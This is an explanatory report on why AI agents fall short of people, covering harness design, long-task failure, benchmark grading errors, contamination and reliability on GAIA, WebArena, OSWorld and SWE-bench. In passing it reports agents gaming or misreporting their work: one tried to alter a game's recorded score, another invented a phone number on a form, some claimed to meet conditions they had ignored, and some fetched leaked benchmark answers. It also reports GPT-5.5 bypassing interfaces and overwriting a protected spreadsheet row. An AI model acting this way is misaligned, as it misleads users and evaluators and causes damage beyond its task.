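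*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, an essay from May 2026, makes a blunter forecast about the code teams have been writing to make plans, retry failed actions, condense the conversation and decide when to stop. It predicts that almost all of this code will "dissolve into the next generation of models", and that teams that treat it as permanent will spend a year removing it. Magentic-One's Orchestrator consists largely of such code.

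McAteer explains how this could happen. AI companies now train models inside harnesses by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for actions that lead to success. The model learns to do what the harness used to make it do, and engineers delete the instructions it no longer needs. One example is compaction, the summarising of earlier work when a conversation grows too long for the model to take in. Harnesses did this at first, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work with it. McAteer reports that Anthropic recently deleted 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions.

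McAteer does not expect the harness to disappear. Permissions have to stay outside the model, because a model that sets its own permissions is no longer restricted. McAteer thinks harnesses will increasingly manage how agents deal with people, such as when an agent may interrupt them and which decisions need their approval.

Early evidence suggested that elaborate designs received too much credit. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared three coding agents with much simpler methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents debugged their code, explored alternative solutions or reflected on their mistakes. One of the simple methods asked the model again when its code failed the example tests, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. It did about as well as the best of the elaborate agents, one of which cost over 50 times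 as much to run. The researchers concluded that nobody had yet shown that planning, reflection or debugging caused the gains, but said these methods might help with harder programming.

The constant rewriting of harnesses is weaker evidence for the Big Model camp than it first appears. If the harness made no difference, developers would have no reason to keep rebuilding it. The rewriting fits better with the narrower claim that each model needs a different harness and that the best one tends to get simpler. Both sides also have commercial interests, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell models and many of their critics sell harnesses. The founder of a company that makes software for building agents said at an OpenAI event, "I'm not even sure these guys want me to exist," according to Conffab's article.

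### Long tasks

An agent may have every tool it needs and a model that can do each part of a task, and still fail because the task has many parts. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, developed this explanation from data collected by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and compares agents by their time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time.

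Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argues that an agent that can do an eight-hour task may struggle with a sixteen-hour one, even if it is just two eight-hour tasks in a row, because the agent has to complete both halves. If it has a 50% chance of completing each half, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. The model assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failure for every minute the task would take a person.

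This pattern fitted METR's results reasonably well. Ord thought it suggested that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, that failing any one of them ruins the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because people are better at correcting themselves. Ord also pointed out that METR had combined the results of people with different abilities, which could also explain the slower fall.

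In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord revised this account, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton which found that the risk of failure falls as a task continues. An agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first. But if a person and an agent both had a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks of a certain length, the person would still be more likely to succeed at much longer ones.

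Researchers at XLANG Lab instead blame agents' tendency to lose track of the task as a whole, though they found agents generally good at individual actions. Their benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), consists of desktop tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours each, and the best agent completed only about a fifth of them. An agent has to remember the rules it was given, the facts it has found, the decisions it has made and what it still needs to check. It often keeps these only in its own condensed reasoning, and by the time it produces the final document, it has lost some of them.

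In one task, the agent processes purchase orders while messages arrive in a team chat. A new message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents tended to ignore the chat and keep following the old rules, so an order could be wrong even when each click was correct.

Accumulating errors and forgetting are different problems. If agents mainly forget, the risk of failure should grow as a task continues, because there is more to remember. Hamilton found that it falls. The two findings may still be compatible. METR's tasks were mostly technical problems with clear goals, which may require agents to track less changing information than office work does. Ord also noted in 2025 that the risk can appear to fall across a mix of easy and hard tasks even if it is constant within each task. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so those still running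 later are mostly working on easy ones.

The XLANG researchers think task length is only part of the problem. Agents also struggled with some tasks that take a person only a few minutes, such as closing a pop-up that keeps moving. The researchers argue that agents need to respond to changing screens, keep a record of the whole task and repair their own mistakes more than they need larger models or more steps. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on repairing mistakes.

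### Faulty measurement

Each of these explanations assumes that the scores are roughly right. *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, questioned that assumption. It criticised benchmarks, such as WebArena, that invite overfitting because they have no hidden tasks. An overfitted agent may score well but break when a website changes.

In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (May 2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmarks both overstate and understate what agents can do. They overstate it because a benchmark needs precise tasks that a program can grade, and companies can most easily train their models on such tasks. Some testing platforms also serve as training platforms. In real work, the requirements are often unclear until someone has started.

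Benchmarks understate ability when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA that a person could have solved in seconds. They also limit spending on each attempt. An engineer at Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, and hundreds of such attempts would be too expensive for any benchmark. Average scores are therefore weak evidence of what an agent can do with a large budget and occasional help.

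Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recommend supplementing benchmarks with a few long, realistic projects that people examine closely. In their first, an agent built a simple iPhone app, got it through Apple's approval process and published it. A person had to step in when the agent forgot where its login details were, and it invented a phone number for the application form. The project cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing and submitting the app and most of the rest on monitoring its status. A single trial like this can show that an agent is able to do a task, but not how often it would succeed.

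Errors in the tests also affect scores. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives the example of τ-bench, a customer service test, which marked an agent that did nothing as correct on 38% of its airline tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* emphasises the opposite error. It describes a score as the product of a series of stages, "not a direct observation of capability". A task may be impossible, the log may omit what the agent saw, the checker may reject a good answer, or a single percentage may hide why the agent failed.

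The 2026 audit found that about 15% of the recorded failures it examined had been wrongly marked as failures. It did not examine recorded successes, so it could not detect scores that were too high. It also confirmed that most of the failures were real, so poor measurement can account for only part of the gap.

This explanation risks becoming too flexible. If benchmarks can err in either direction, any surprising score can be attributed to flaws in the benchmark. The explanation is convincing only when someone identifies a particular fault and estimates how much it changed the result.

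### Agents that avoid the interface

Steelman Labs, which develops models for operating computers, published *Computer use is far from solved* in July 2026. The company accepts that perception, planning and memory are difficult for agents, but it thinks most researchers have overlooked a simpler problem: agents mostly avoid the buttons, menus and forms that people use.

The company takes its examples from OSWorld 2.0. When asked to book a hotel suite, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the internal address where the site sends reservations, and sent one there directly. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game but tried to change the recorded score instead.

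Steelman Labs considers it a sign of weakness, not ingenuity, when agents work out how a website communicates with its server, because doing so is much harder than clicking a button. The company thinks agents do this because they cannot use the interface as well as a person can. They take a screenshot, think and then act, by which time the screen may have changed. The company cites WebGames, a set of simple web tasks that need ordinary reactions and control of the mouse, on which people succeed more than 95% of the time and models do far worse.

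Steelman Labs calls larger models and more tokens "a dead end". It proposes separating planning from a fast "manipulator" that watches the screen continuously and controls the mouse and keyboard. The company is developing this manipulator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It supports the proposal with a demonstration video but no test scores.

The evidence from OSWorld 2.0 is mixed. The XLANG researchers confirm that agents react too slowly to moving items. They also worry about agents bypassing the interface, because software may not be designed for that and the side effects can be harmful. But they found this in about a third of the tasks attempted by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, while Steelman Labs says it happened in most tasks. The XLANG researchers also concluded that clicking and typing were not the main reasons agents failed.

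The purchase-order task illustrates the disagreement. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row, the kind of damage Steelman Labs warns about. Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it failed because it missed an approval. Better mouse control might have prevented GPT-5.5's mistake, but it would not have helped Opus 4.7, which had overlooked a message.

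### Where the explanations agree and where they part

Some of these views are compatible. If agents fail at long tasks because they lose information, a harness that stores it should help. McAteer reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when its harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise its work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) presents a system for long tasks that gives an agent both a mouse and a command line, where it can run typed instructions and inspect files. Its developers consider the command line useful, but Steelman Labs would see heavy reliance on it as avoiding the real problem.

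Improving the base model may also be enough to let agents manage longer tasks. According to Ord's 2026 essay, newer models had a lower risk of failure at every point in a task, though the rate at which that risk declined during the task had hardly changed. The XLANG researchers doubt that better models will be enough for office work.

The sharpest disagreement is over how long the benefits of a good harness last. Big Harness supporters expect that adding a missing tool or improving the design will produce a large gain with the same model. Their opponents can accept that gain, provided it shrinks as models improve. A single comparison like Harness-Bench can't settle this, so researchers would have to retest the same harnesses with several generations of models.

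Other comparisons would test the remaining explanations. If an agent can do each part of a task separately but not the whole, the task's length is the likely cause. If it fails at the parts too, it has some other problem. If correcting the grading closes a gap without any change to the agent, the grading caused the gap. Steelman Labs' view implies that larger models will keep failing at interfaces that require quick reactions until they have a faster way to act.

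The table applies the four main explanations to five areas. Their supporters have not made explicit predictions for every area, so some entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Area | Missing tools and poor design | Weak base models | Long tasks | Faulty measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | With the same model, better tools for editing and testing files produce large gains. | New models in simple harnesses match or beat older models in elaborate ones. | Agents fix small bugs reliably but fail more often as projects get longer. | Some code that passes the tests would not satisfy the people who maintain the software. |
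| Video | Adding a video tool closes most of the gap. | The gap remains until base models can interpret moving images well. | Agents understand short clips but lose track of long recordings. | Some questions can be answered from a transcript, so scores overstate how well agents watch. |
| Long web tasks | Notes, checks and fallbacks greatly reduce failures. | Newer models do better at every length without special harnesses. | Success falls with length even when agents can do every part. | Broken sites and strict grading account for a substantial share of failures. |
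| Computer use | Adding missing actions or a command line raises scores substantially. | Newer models succeed with only basic mouse and keyboard tools. | Agents approach people on short tasks but trail far behind on work that takes hours. | High scores on tidy tests do not carry over to ordinary work. |
| Teams of agents | A well-divided team beats a single agent with the same model and tools. | The advantage of a team shrinks as models improve. | Teams help if they preserve information and catch errors, and hurt if they lose information between agents. | Much of a team's lead disappears when a single agent has the same budget. |

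## Whether agents have caught up with people on GAIA, WebArena and AssistantBench

By mid-2026, the best agents had matched the human score on GAIA and come close to it on WebArena. AssistantBench has no human score for comparison, and the best result on Princeton University's leaderboard is still below 40%.

| Benchmark | Magentic-One, 2024 | Best listed score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 38.0% | 93.4% (June 2026) | 92% |
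| WebArena | 32.8% | 74.3% (mid-2026) | 78.2% |
| AssistantBench, partial credit | 27.7% | 38.8% (a 2025 model) | no figure |

### Who holds the records

CustomGPT.ai's entry, dated 3 June 2026, led GAIA's official leaderboard in July. According to *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness*, the system answered 281 of 301 questions correctly. GAIA's maintainers keep the answers secret and scored the entry themselves.

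The system scored 98% on Level 1, 92% on Level 2 and about 89% on Level 3, while people scored 94%, 92% and 87%. Magentic-One's score had dropped 32 points between the easiest and hardest levels, so the best agents' scores now drop much less on hard questions than they used to.

The company's account and the leaderboard differ on some details. The leaderboard's Level 3 figure corresponds to 43 correct answers out of 49, but the company reports 44, and only 44 fits the total of 281. The leaderboard lists GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and two smaller models, while the company mentions Claude, Gemini and unspecified OpenAI models, so outsiders can't tell exactly which models produced the score.

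The system's lead over people is about four of 301 questions, or roughly one percentage point, which is within the margin of error of nearly three points either way. The leaderboard also shows only each system's best run, which favours lucky runs. Saying that the system matches the human score is safer than saying that it exceeds it.

Other teams are close behind. Steel, a company that provides web browsers for AI agents, keeps a copy of the leaderboard. In April 2026, that copy listed two systems tied at 92.36%, one from Alibaba Cloud and one from a Chinese group that includes Suzhou AI Lab. Most of the top entries combine models from several companies, and Alibaba's used six.

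WebTactix, which runs on DeepSeek v3.2, has the highest WebArena score in Steel's June 2026 list. Its developers report 74.34%, which Steel gives as 594 of 812 tasks, but that is 73.2%. The reported percentage would fit 594 of 799 tasks, so the developers may have left 13 out.

Either figure is within the margin of error of the students' 78.2%, which came from just 170 tasks, so WebTactix may be slightly worse than the students or equal to them. Its result also doesn't represent the strongest models of 2026, since DeepSeek had already released a successor to v3.2.

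The AssistantBench record is older. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (*HAL*) ranks OpenAI's o3 first, running in Browser-Use, an open-source browser harness. It scored 38.8% at a total cost of $15. GPT-5 scored 35.2% in the same harness and cost $42.

These runs covered only 33 of the benchmark's 214 tasks, so the scores have a margin of error of up to 17 points. That is too large to tell whether o3 is better than GPT-5, or whether either is better than Magentic-One, which Fourney and colleagues tested on a larger set of tasks. Peter Kirgis of Princeton University reports that GPT-5 guessed less often than o3 and was right more often when it answered. AssistantBench's partial credit may have rewarded o3 for guessing.

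Princeton has stopped adding new models to the leaderboard while it studies reliability. These figures include no human score and no result from a recent model, so they can't be used to compare agents with people on AssistantBench.

### One model in different harnesses

CustomGPT.ai credits its harness for the GAIA record. Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* gives independent evidence of how much a harness matters. It lists several models that ran in two harnesses on the same 165 public questions. One harness is Princeton's own HAL Generalist. "High" and "low" refer to how much reasoning the model could do before answering.

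| Model | HAL Generalist | Second harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 64.2% | 35.8% |
| o4-mini, low | 58.2% | 47.9% |
| o4-mini, high | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% | 28.5% |

Claude scored 28 points lower in the second harness than in HAL Generalist, while o4-mini on its high setting scored almost the same in both. Claude went from 10 points ahead of o4-mini to 20 points behind. The effect of a harness on the score therefore depends on which model it runs.

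Part of the difference may come from ordinary bugs. Princeton's researchers later found that HAL Generalist had failed every question with an Excel file because a software library was missing.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the opposite comparison in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, keeping the harness constant and changing the model. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the same 165 questions, giving each the same simple loop with tools for browsing, running code and handling files. The scores on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA range from 12.9% to 79.2%.

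This strongly supports the weak-model explanation of the 2024 gap. With a 2026 model, a fairly plain harness scores about twice as high as Magentic-One did with its ledgers and team of agents. But 79% is still 13 points below the human score, which the elaborate systems at the top of the leaderboard have matched. Better models probably account for most of the progress since 2024, and harnesses that check answers and combine several models for much of the rest. This split is only approximate because the 79% and the 93% come from different sets of questions.

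The harness seems to have mattered more on WebArena. Using GPT-4o, Magentic-One scored 32.8% there, and WebOperator, a later system on Steel's list, scored 54.6%. That 22-point gain is almost as large as the remaining gap between WebOperator and the students. However, WebArena's tasks are all public, so later developers had more opportunity to adapt their systems to them.

A harness that scores higher can also cost more. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested Claude Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web in two harnesses. The model scored 40.0% in Browser-Use, at a cost of $1,577, and 36.7% in the simpler SeeAct, at a cost of $246.

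### Answers the agents could look up

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data or in pages that an agent can find during the test. GAIA is especially exposed because its questions require web searches and the answers to 165 of them are public.

Kirgis (2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched the web and came across a benchmark's dataset. The agent went to the benchmark's page and found the answer there. GAIA's scoring would count an answer found this way the same as one the agent had worked out.

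Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes similar behaviour on GAIA. An audit of HAL Generalist found that the agent could open a file containing the correct answer, that some folder names revealed which benchmark it was taking, and that in many cases it went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The researchers removed the answers and the benchmark's name from the files and blocked the websites.

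The scores in the two-harness table probably predate these repairs, so some may be too high. Part of Claude's 28-point advantage in HAL Generalist could have come from easier access to the answers. The 79.2% is more trustworthy because Princeton published it with the repairs in place.

GAIA's maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the public questions because it was "no longer informative". The secret answers protect the 93% score from simple copying, and CustomGPT.ai says it also blocked its system from GAIA's datasets. Secrecy offers less protection against gradual tuning, because a team can submit successive versions and keep the changes that raise its score. CustomGPT.ai's winning entry is labelled version 22, but the label doesn't show how many earlier versions the company submitted.

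WebArena uses copies of websites that testers can cut off from the internet so that an agent can't look up the answers. But its tasks are public, so developers can tune their systems to them.

### Overestimates on live websites

In early 2025, some developers reported success rates of nearly 90% on WebVoyager, a popular test that uses 15 live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (*An Illusion of Progress*, 2025) suspected that the test was too easy, so they created Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 websites, and ran six agents on it. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled any disagreement.

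OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56%. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%. Browser Use had a reported score of 89% on WebVoyager but completed only 30% of the new tasks.

The researchers traced the difference partly to shortcuts. They wrote a simple program that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer without doing anything else on the site. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web and 3% of the hard tasks.

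The grading was also too generous. WebVoyager's judge is a language model that receives the agent's final message along with the screenshots. Agents sometimes reported meeting a condition that they had ignored, and the judge counted it as met.

The researchers wanted to test navigation alone, so they started each agent on the right website and told it not to use Google. This made the study harder than everyday use, since a person with the same task could search. Some of the fall from 89% to 30% is therefore due to the ban on Google.

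Agents have improved a lot on these tasks since then. By mid-2026, Steel listed Browser Use's commercial service at 97.0% on Online-Mind2Web. Developers can use different judges, so their scores may not be comparable. Still, Xue and colleagues' findings describe the agents of early 2025 and should not be used to estimate what agents can do now.

WebArena's scoring scripts pass some failed runs and reject some successful ones. Xue and colleagues report results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 human-labelled agent runs from five benchmarks. When the scripts marked a WebArena run as successful, people agreed only 79% of the time. However, the scripts rejected so many successful runs that the overall scores were too low. People judged that Claude 3.7 had succeeded in 55.1% of its WebArena runs, compared with 30.8% according to the scripts. For GPT-4o, the figures were 42.3% and 25.6%.

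### Failures that were not failures

The July 2026 audit in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* is the most detailed check of runs that benchmarks marked as failures. Of the 150 runs it covered, 57 came from OSWorld, which tests desktop tasks, and 93 came from four web benchmarks, including 23 each from WebArena and AssistantBench.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people, who did not see the models' verdicts, then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. The researchers settled disputed cases by majority and accepted the models' shared verdict on the other 46 runs.

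The audit found that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done acceptable work and the checker had rejected it. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken. In one rejected run, a WebArena agent had correctly listed five posts that recommended a single book.

The true rate of wrong verdicts could plausibly be between 10% and 22%, even before allowing for disagreement among the reviewers. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, one of the language models judged 8% of the verdicts wrong, while one group of people judged 20% wrong. Without screenshots, the models found only about half as many wrongly rejected runs.

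WebTactix holds the current record, at about 74%. If its failures included the same share of acceptable work as the audited WebArena runs (five in 23), its score would rise to about 80%, slightly above the students' score. But with only 23 runs, the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 42%. The students' score might also rise if the scripts had rejected some of their correct work, and removing the false successes that AgentRewardBench revealed would lower both scores.

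Grading errors can therefore decide whether agents or people are ahead on WebArena today, but they could not have explained the 45-point gap of 2024. Magentic-One failed about 67% of the tasks that year, and correcting a fifth of those failures would have added only 15 points.

The audit also looked at why agents failed in the 122 cases that were genuine failures. The most common specific problem, at 30%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Planning errors caused 35% of the failures. Choosing the wrong button or mishandling a tool was much less common. Repetition was also the most common problem in Magentic-One's logs.

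### Getting the same answer twice

Most benchmark scores come from one attempt at each task, so they don't measure whether an agent can succeed at the same task repeatedly. People who rely on an agent every day need to know that too.

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of completing a task, and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that it succeeds *k* times in a row is

*p*ᵏ

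An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row, and a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

The formula applies to a single task, so it can't be used with only an average score over many tasks. Suppose two agents both score 80%, and the first has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. In five attempts at each question, it will get only about 33% of the questions right every time, but nearly all of them right at least once. The second agent answers the same 80% of the questions correctly on every attempt and fails the rest, so its user can learn which questions to avoid.

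To find out which pattern real agents follow, Rabanser and colleagues ran each GAIA question five times. They measured consistency on each question as

(2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it approaches 0 as the results approach an even split. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

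The agent with the highest accuracy, 79.2%, had an average consistency of 0.84. The consistency formula implies that it gave mixed results on between a sixth and a quarter of the questions. It answered roughly 59% to 74% of all the questions correctly all five times. That is much higher than the 31% expected if every question had the same chance of success, but lower than its 79.2% accuracy.

The researchers' overall reliability score combines consistency, how well the agent handles reworded questions and faulty tools, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. They found "barely any improvement" in reliability on GAIA over two years of new models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

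This finding concerns reliability, which the researchers deliberately measured separately from accuracy. An agent that scored 25.7% on GAIA received the same overall reliability score, 0.82, as one that scored 76.2%, though most users would prefer the second, which was right about three times as often. The least accurate agent was as consistent as the most accurate one, mainly because it failed so regularly. The results also come from a single harness, and a harness that checks its answers more thoroughly might be more consistent.

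The confidence results are more worrying for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. Across random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the most accurate agent was more confident in the correct one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For another agent, with a lower accuracy of 68.5%, the figure was 80%, so a less accurate agent can be better at flagging the answers that need checking.

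### A harder successor to GAIA

In GAIA, nothing changes while the agent works on a question, and it can take an hour without penalty. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which events continue while the agent is thinking. The researchers work at Meta, and some of them also created GAIA.

Gaia2 tests agents on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and taxis. People wrote 800 of its 1,120 scenarios, and the rest are altered versions. In one scenario, the agent must message the colleagues the user is meeting that day to ask who is ordering the cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. In another, if a friend writes back to suggest a different time for a property viewing, the agent must update the calendar.

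The grading differs from GAIA's too. A program compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message or booking a cab, with a list of the actions the task required. The agent can read any amount without penalty. On 450 runs that people had labelled, the program agreed with the labels 98% of the time, while a language model judging on its own agreed 72% of the time.

The table shows the scores for three models in the same simple harness.

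| Skill | GPT-5, high | Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 79.6% | 60.6% | 17.5% |
| Carrying out a series of actions | 69.2% | 62.1% | 8.3% |
| Asking about unclear requests | 51.9% | 27.3% | 4.4% |
| Adapting to new events | 40.4% | 42.1% | 6.2% |
| Coping with errors and distractions | 35.4% | 31.2% | 4.6% |
| Working through other agents | 17.9% | 32.5% | 5.2% |
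| Acting on time | 0.0% | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| Overall | 42.1% | 37.8% | 7.4% |

The models did best at the skills that GAIA already tests and much worse at the new ones. GPT-5 scored zero for acting on time, mostly because it was too slow. Its score rose to 34.4% when the clock was stopped while it was thinking. More reasoning helped it elsewhere in the test but made it miss deadlines.

Froger and colleagues say that an average person can solve every task, although people took longer than all the models, partly because the interface was unfamiliar to them. The paper does not report a human success rate measured under the same conditions. Its table covers models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

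The fall from 93% on GAIA to 42% on Gaia2 reflects more than a changing environment. The GAIA record belongs to a system that combines several models in an elaborate harness, while the Gaia2 scores come from single models in a plain one. Gaia2 also has no web browsing. *ARE (2025)*, an earlier paper on the test, emphasises abilities that fixed benchmarks leave out and that an excellent research agent could lack, such as starting a task at the right moment without a reminder.

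### What a score above the human baseline means

GAIA scores are evidence of progress. The best systems now answer the questions about as accurately as the educated people who set the human score. In 2024 the gap was 54 points, and contamination or grading errors can't explain a gain that large.

The two percentages are not fully comparable, because the human score is for individuals working alone, while CustomGPT.ai's system uses several models and repeatedly checks its own work. A fair human equivalent would be a small group who compared answers before submitting one. Such a group would almost certainly have scored above 92%, since Mialon and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of the two annotators had answered correctly.

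Matching people's average score doesn't mean that an agent can replace a person on the same work. At 93% accuracy, about seven answers in every hundred are wrong. If the system is as poor at recognising its own mistakes as the most accurate agent in Princeton's tests, its user has to check all hundred answers to find them. CustomGPT.ai says that exceeding the human score on GAIA doesn't make its system better than people in general.

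## Software engineering: whether tools or models closed the gap

Magentic-One could not compete at repairing existing software in 2024, because its Coder wrote a complete new program for every request. By June 2026, the best models were solving about 95% of the tasks in the best-known test of such repairs. Coding gives better evidence than most fields on whether tools or models caused the improvement, because researchers have tested both weak and strong models with little more than a command line.

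### Fixing a bug in someone else's code

Projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, keep public lists of issues, which are bug reports and feature requests. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve of it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. It keeps the 2,294 that resolved an issue and came with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it.

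The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's whole repository (its code folder) as it stood before the fix. It must write a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass, which helps catch patches that break something else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

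Much of the difficulty is finding the code that needs to change. The average issue is 195 words long and the average repository has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, but the human fix changed an average of only 33 lines in one or two files.

One of the smaller tasks, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), concerns Django, a set of tools for building websites. When someone logs in, a Django function looks up the username in a database. The issue was that it did so even when there was no username. The human fix added two lines that end the function early if the username or password is missing.

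Magentic-One's Coder could easily have written those two lines. But a standalone program containing them would have changed nothing, because websites run the function in Django's own file. An agent has to search thousands of files for that function and then read the surrounding code, because the function sometimes takes the username from another field, such as an email address. The new check must come after that step, or nobody could log in to a site that uses email addresses.

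Next, the agent has to insert two lines and leave the rest of the file alone. If it retypes the whole file, it may change or drop something by mistake. Finally, it should run Django's tests and, if one fails, return to the edited file. The harness therefore has to preserve edited files between steps.

In the tests Jimenez and colleagues ran in 2023, a search program picked files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote a patch in one go. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. At one common setting, the search program found none of the relevant files in almost half the tasks. But Claude 2 solved only 4.8% even when the researchers gave it the right files, so poor search was not its only problem.

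### An editor designed for a model

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models need their own software tools, just as human programmers benefit from a good code editor. They gave the model a Linux shell and a few simple commands they had written.

The search commands return a short list of matches and prompt the model to narrow its search if there are more than 50. A viewer shows 100 numbered lines of a file at a time. The edit command replaces a range of lines and shows the result. If an edit would introduce a syntax error, the program discards it and reports the error. To save space, the harness shortens all but the last five results to one line each.

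The researchers tested these choices on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 of the more self-contained tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo throughout.

| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No tools, files picked by a search program | 2.7% |
| Shell only | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| SWE-agent without the edit command | 10.3% |
| SWE-agent without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| SWE-agent without the search commands | 15.7% |
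| SWE-agent with search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| SWE-agent with whole files in the viewer | 12.7% |
| SWE-agent with the full history of results | 15.0% |

The interface raised the score by seven points with no change to the model, a relative gain of nearly two-thirds. The edit command mattered most. The smaller differences are less certain, since three points is only nine tasks. A badly designed search tool was apparently worse than none. When it showed results one at a time, the model often looked through all of them and ran out of budget or space in its context window.

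Editing remained difficult even with the new command. More than half of the runs on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failure.

But better editing alone would not have closed the gap. GPT-4o sorted the failed runs into categories, and it agreed with the researchers on 87% of a hand-labelled sample. It attributed 23.4% of the failures to a series of bad edits and 52% to fixes that were wrong or too narrow. If all the failures in the first group had been successes, SWE-agent's score would have risen to only about 37%.

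### A hundred lines of code

In 2025, SWE-agent's developers removed most of what they had built to make a smaller version, mini-SWE-agent. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes its main loop as 100 lines long. The model's only tool is Bash, a standard shell. The program runs the command in the model's reply, returns the output to the model and repeats until the task is finished.

SourcePulse's *mini-swe-agent by SWE-agent* explains that the program runs each command separately, so changing folders in one command does not affect the next. The agent's progress is kept only in the files it has changed and in the growing record of the conversation. The program has no special viewer, editor or syntax check.

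Mini-swe-agent scored 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experts had checked. Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model with its own harness. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 74% with mini-swe-agent.

With only a shell, a model released in 2023 scored 11% and one released in 2025 scored 65%. The two sets of tasks differ, so the 54-point rise is not an exact measure of progress. But it is more than seven times the gain from SWE-agent's special commands, and better models are the only plausible explanation for most of the rise.

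mini-swe-agent's developers report that their simple harness also beats two commercial ones, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a newer test called DeepSWE. This fits Vats and Golev's finding that the choice of coding harness makes little difference to success rates.

Tools still matter, but a shell already provides the essential ones, since it can search files, change a few lines and run tests. Magentic-One had a shell in ComputerTerminal, although it relied on Coder to write the programs. If Microsoft had told Coder to edit files through the shell, Magentic-One would probably still have done poorly, judging by GPT-4 Turbo's 11%. After 2024, AI companies trained their models to do this kind of work, so the models depended less on the harness.

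### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Scores on Verified have become hard to interpret. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's June 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at 95.0% and 95.5%. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores in February because it had concluded that further gains no longer reflected better programming.

OpenAI had helped create Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. In the later audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required details missing from the issue. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the agent had no reason to add.

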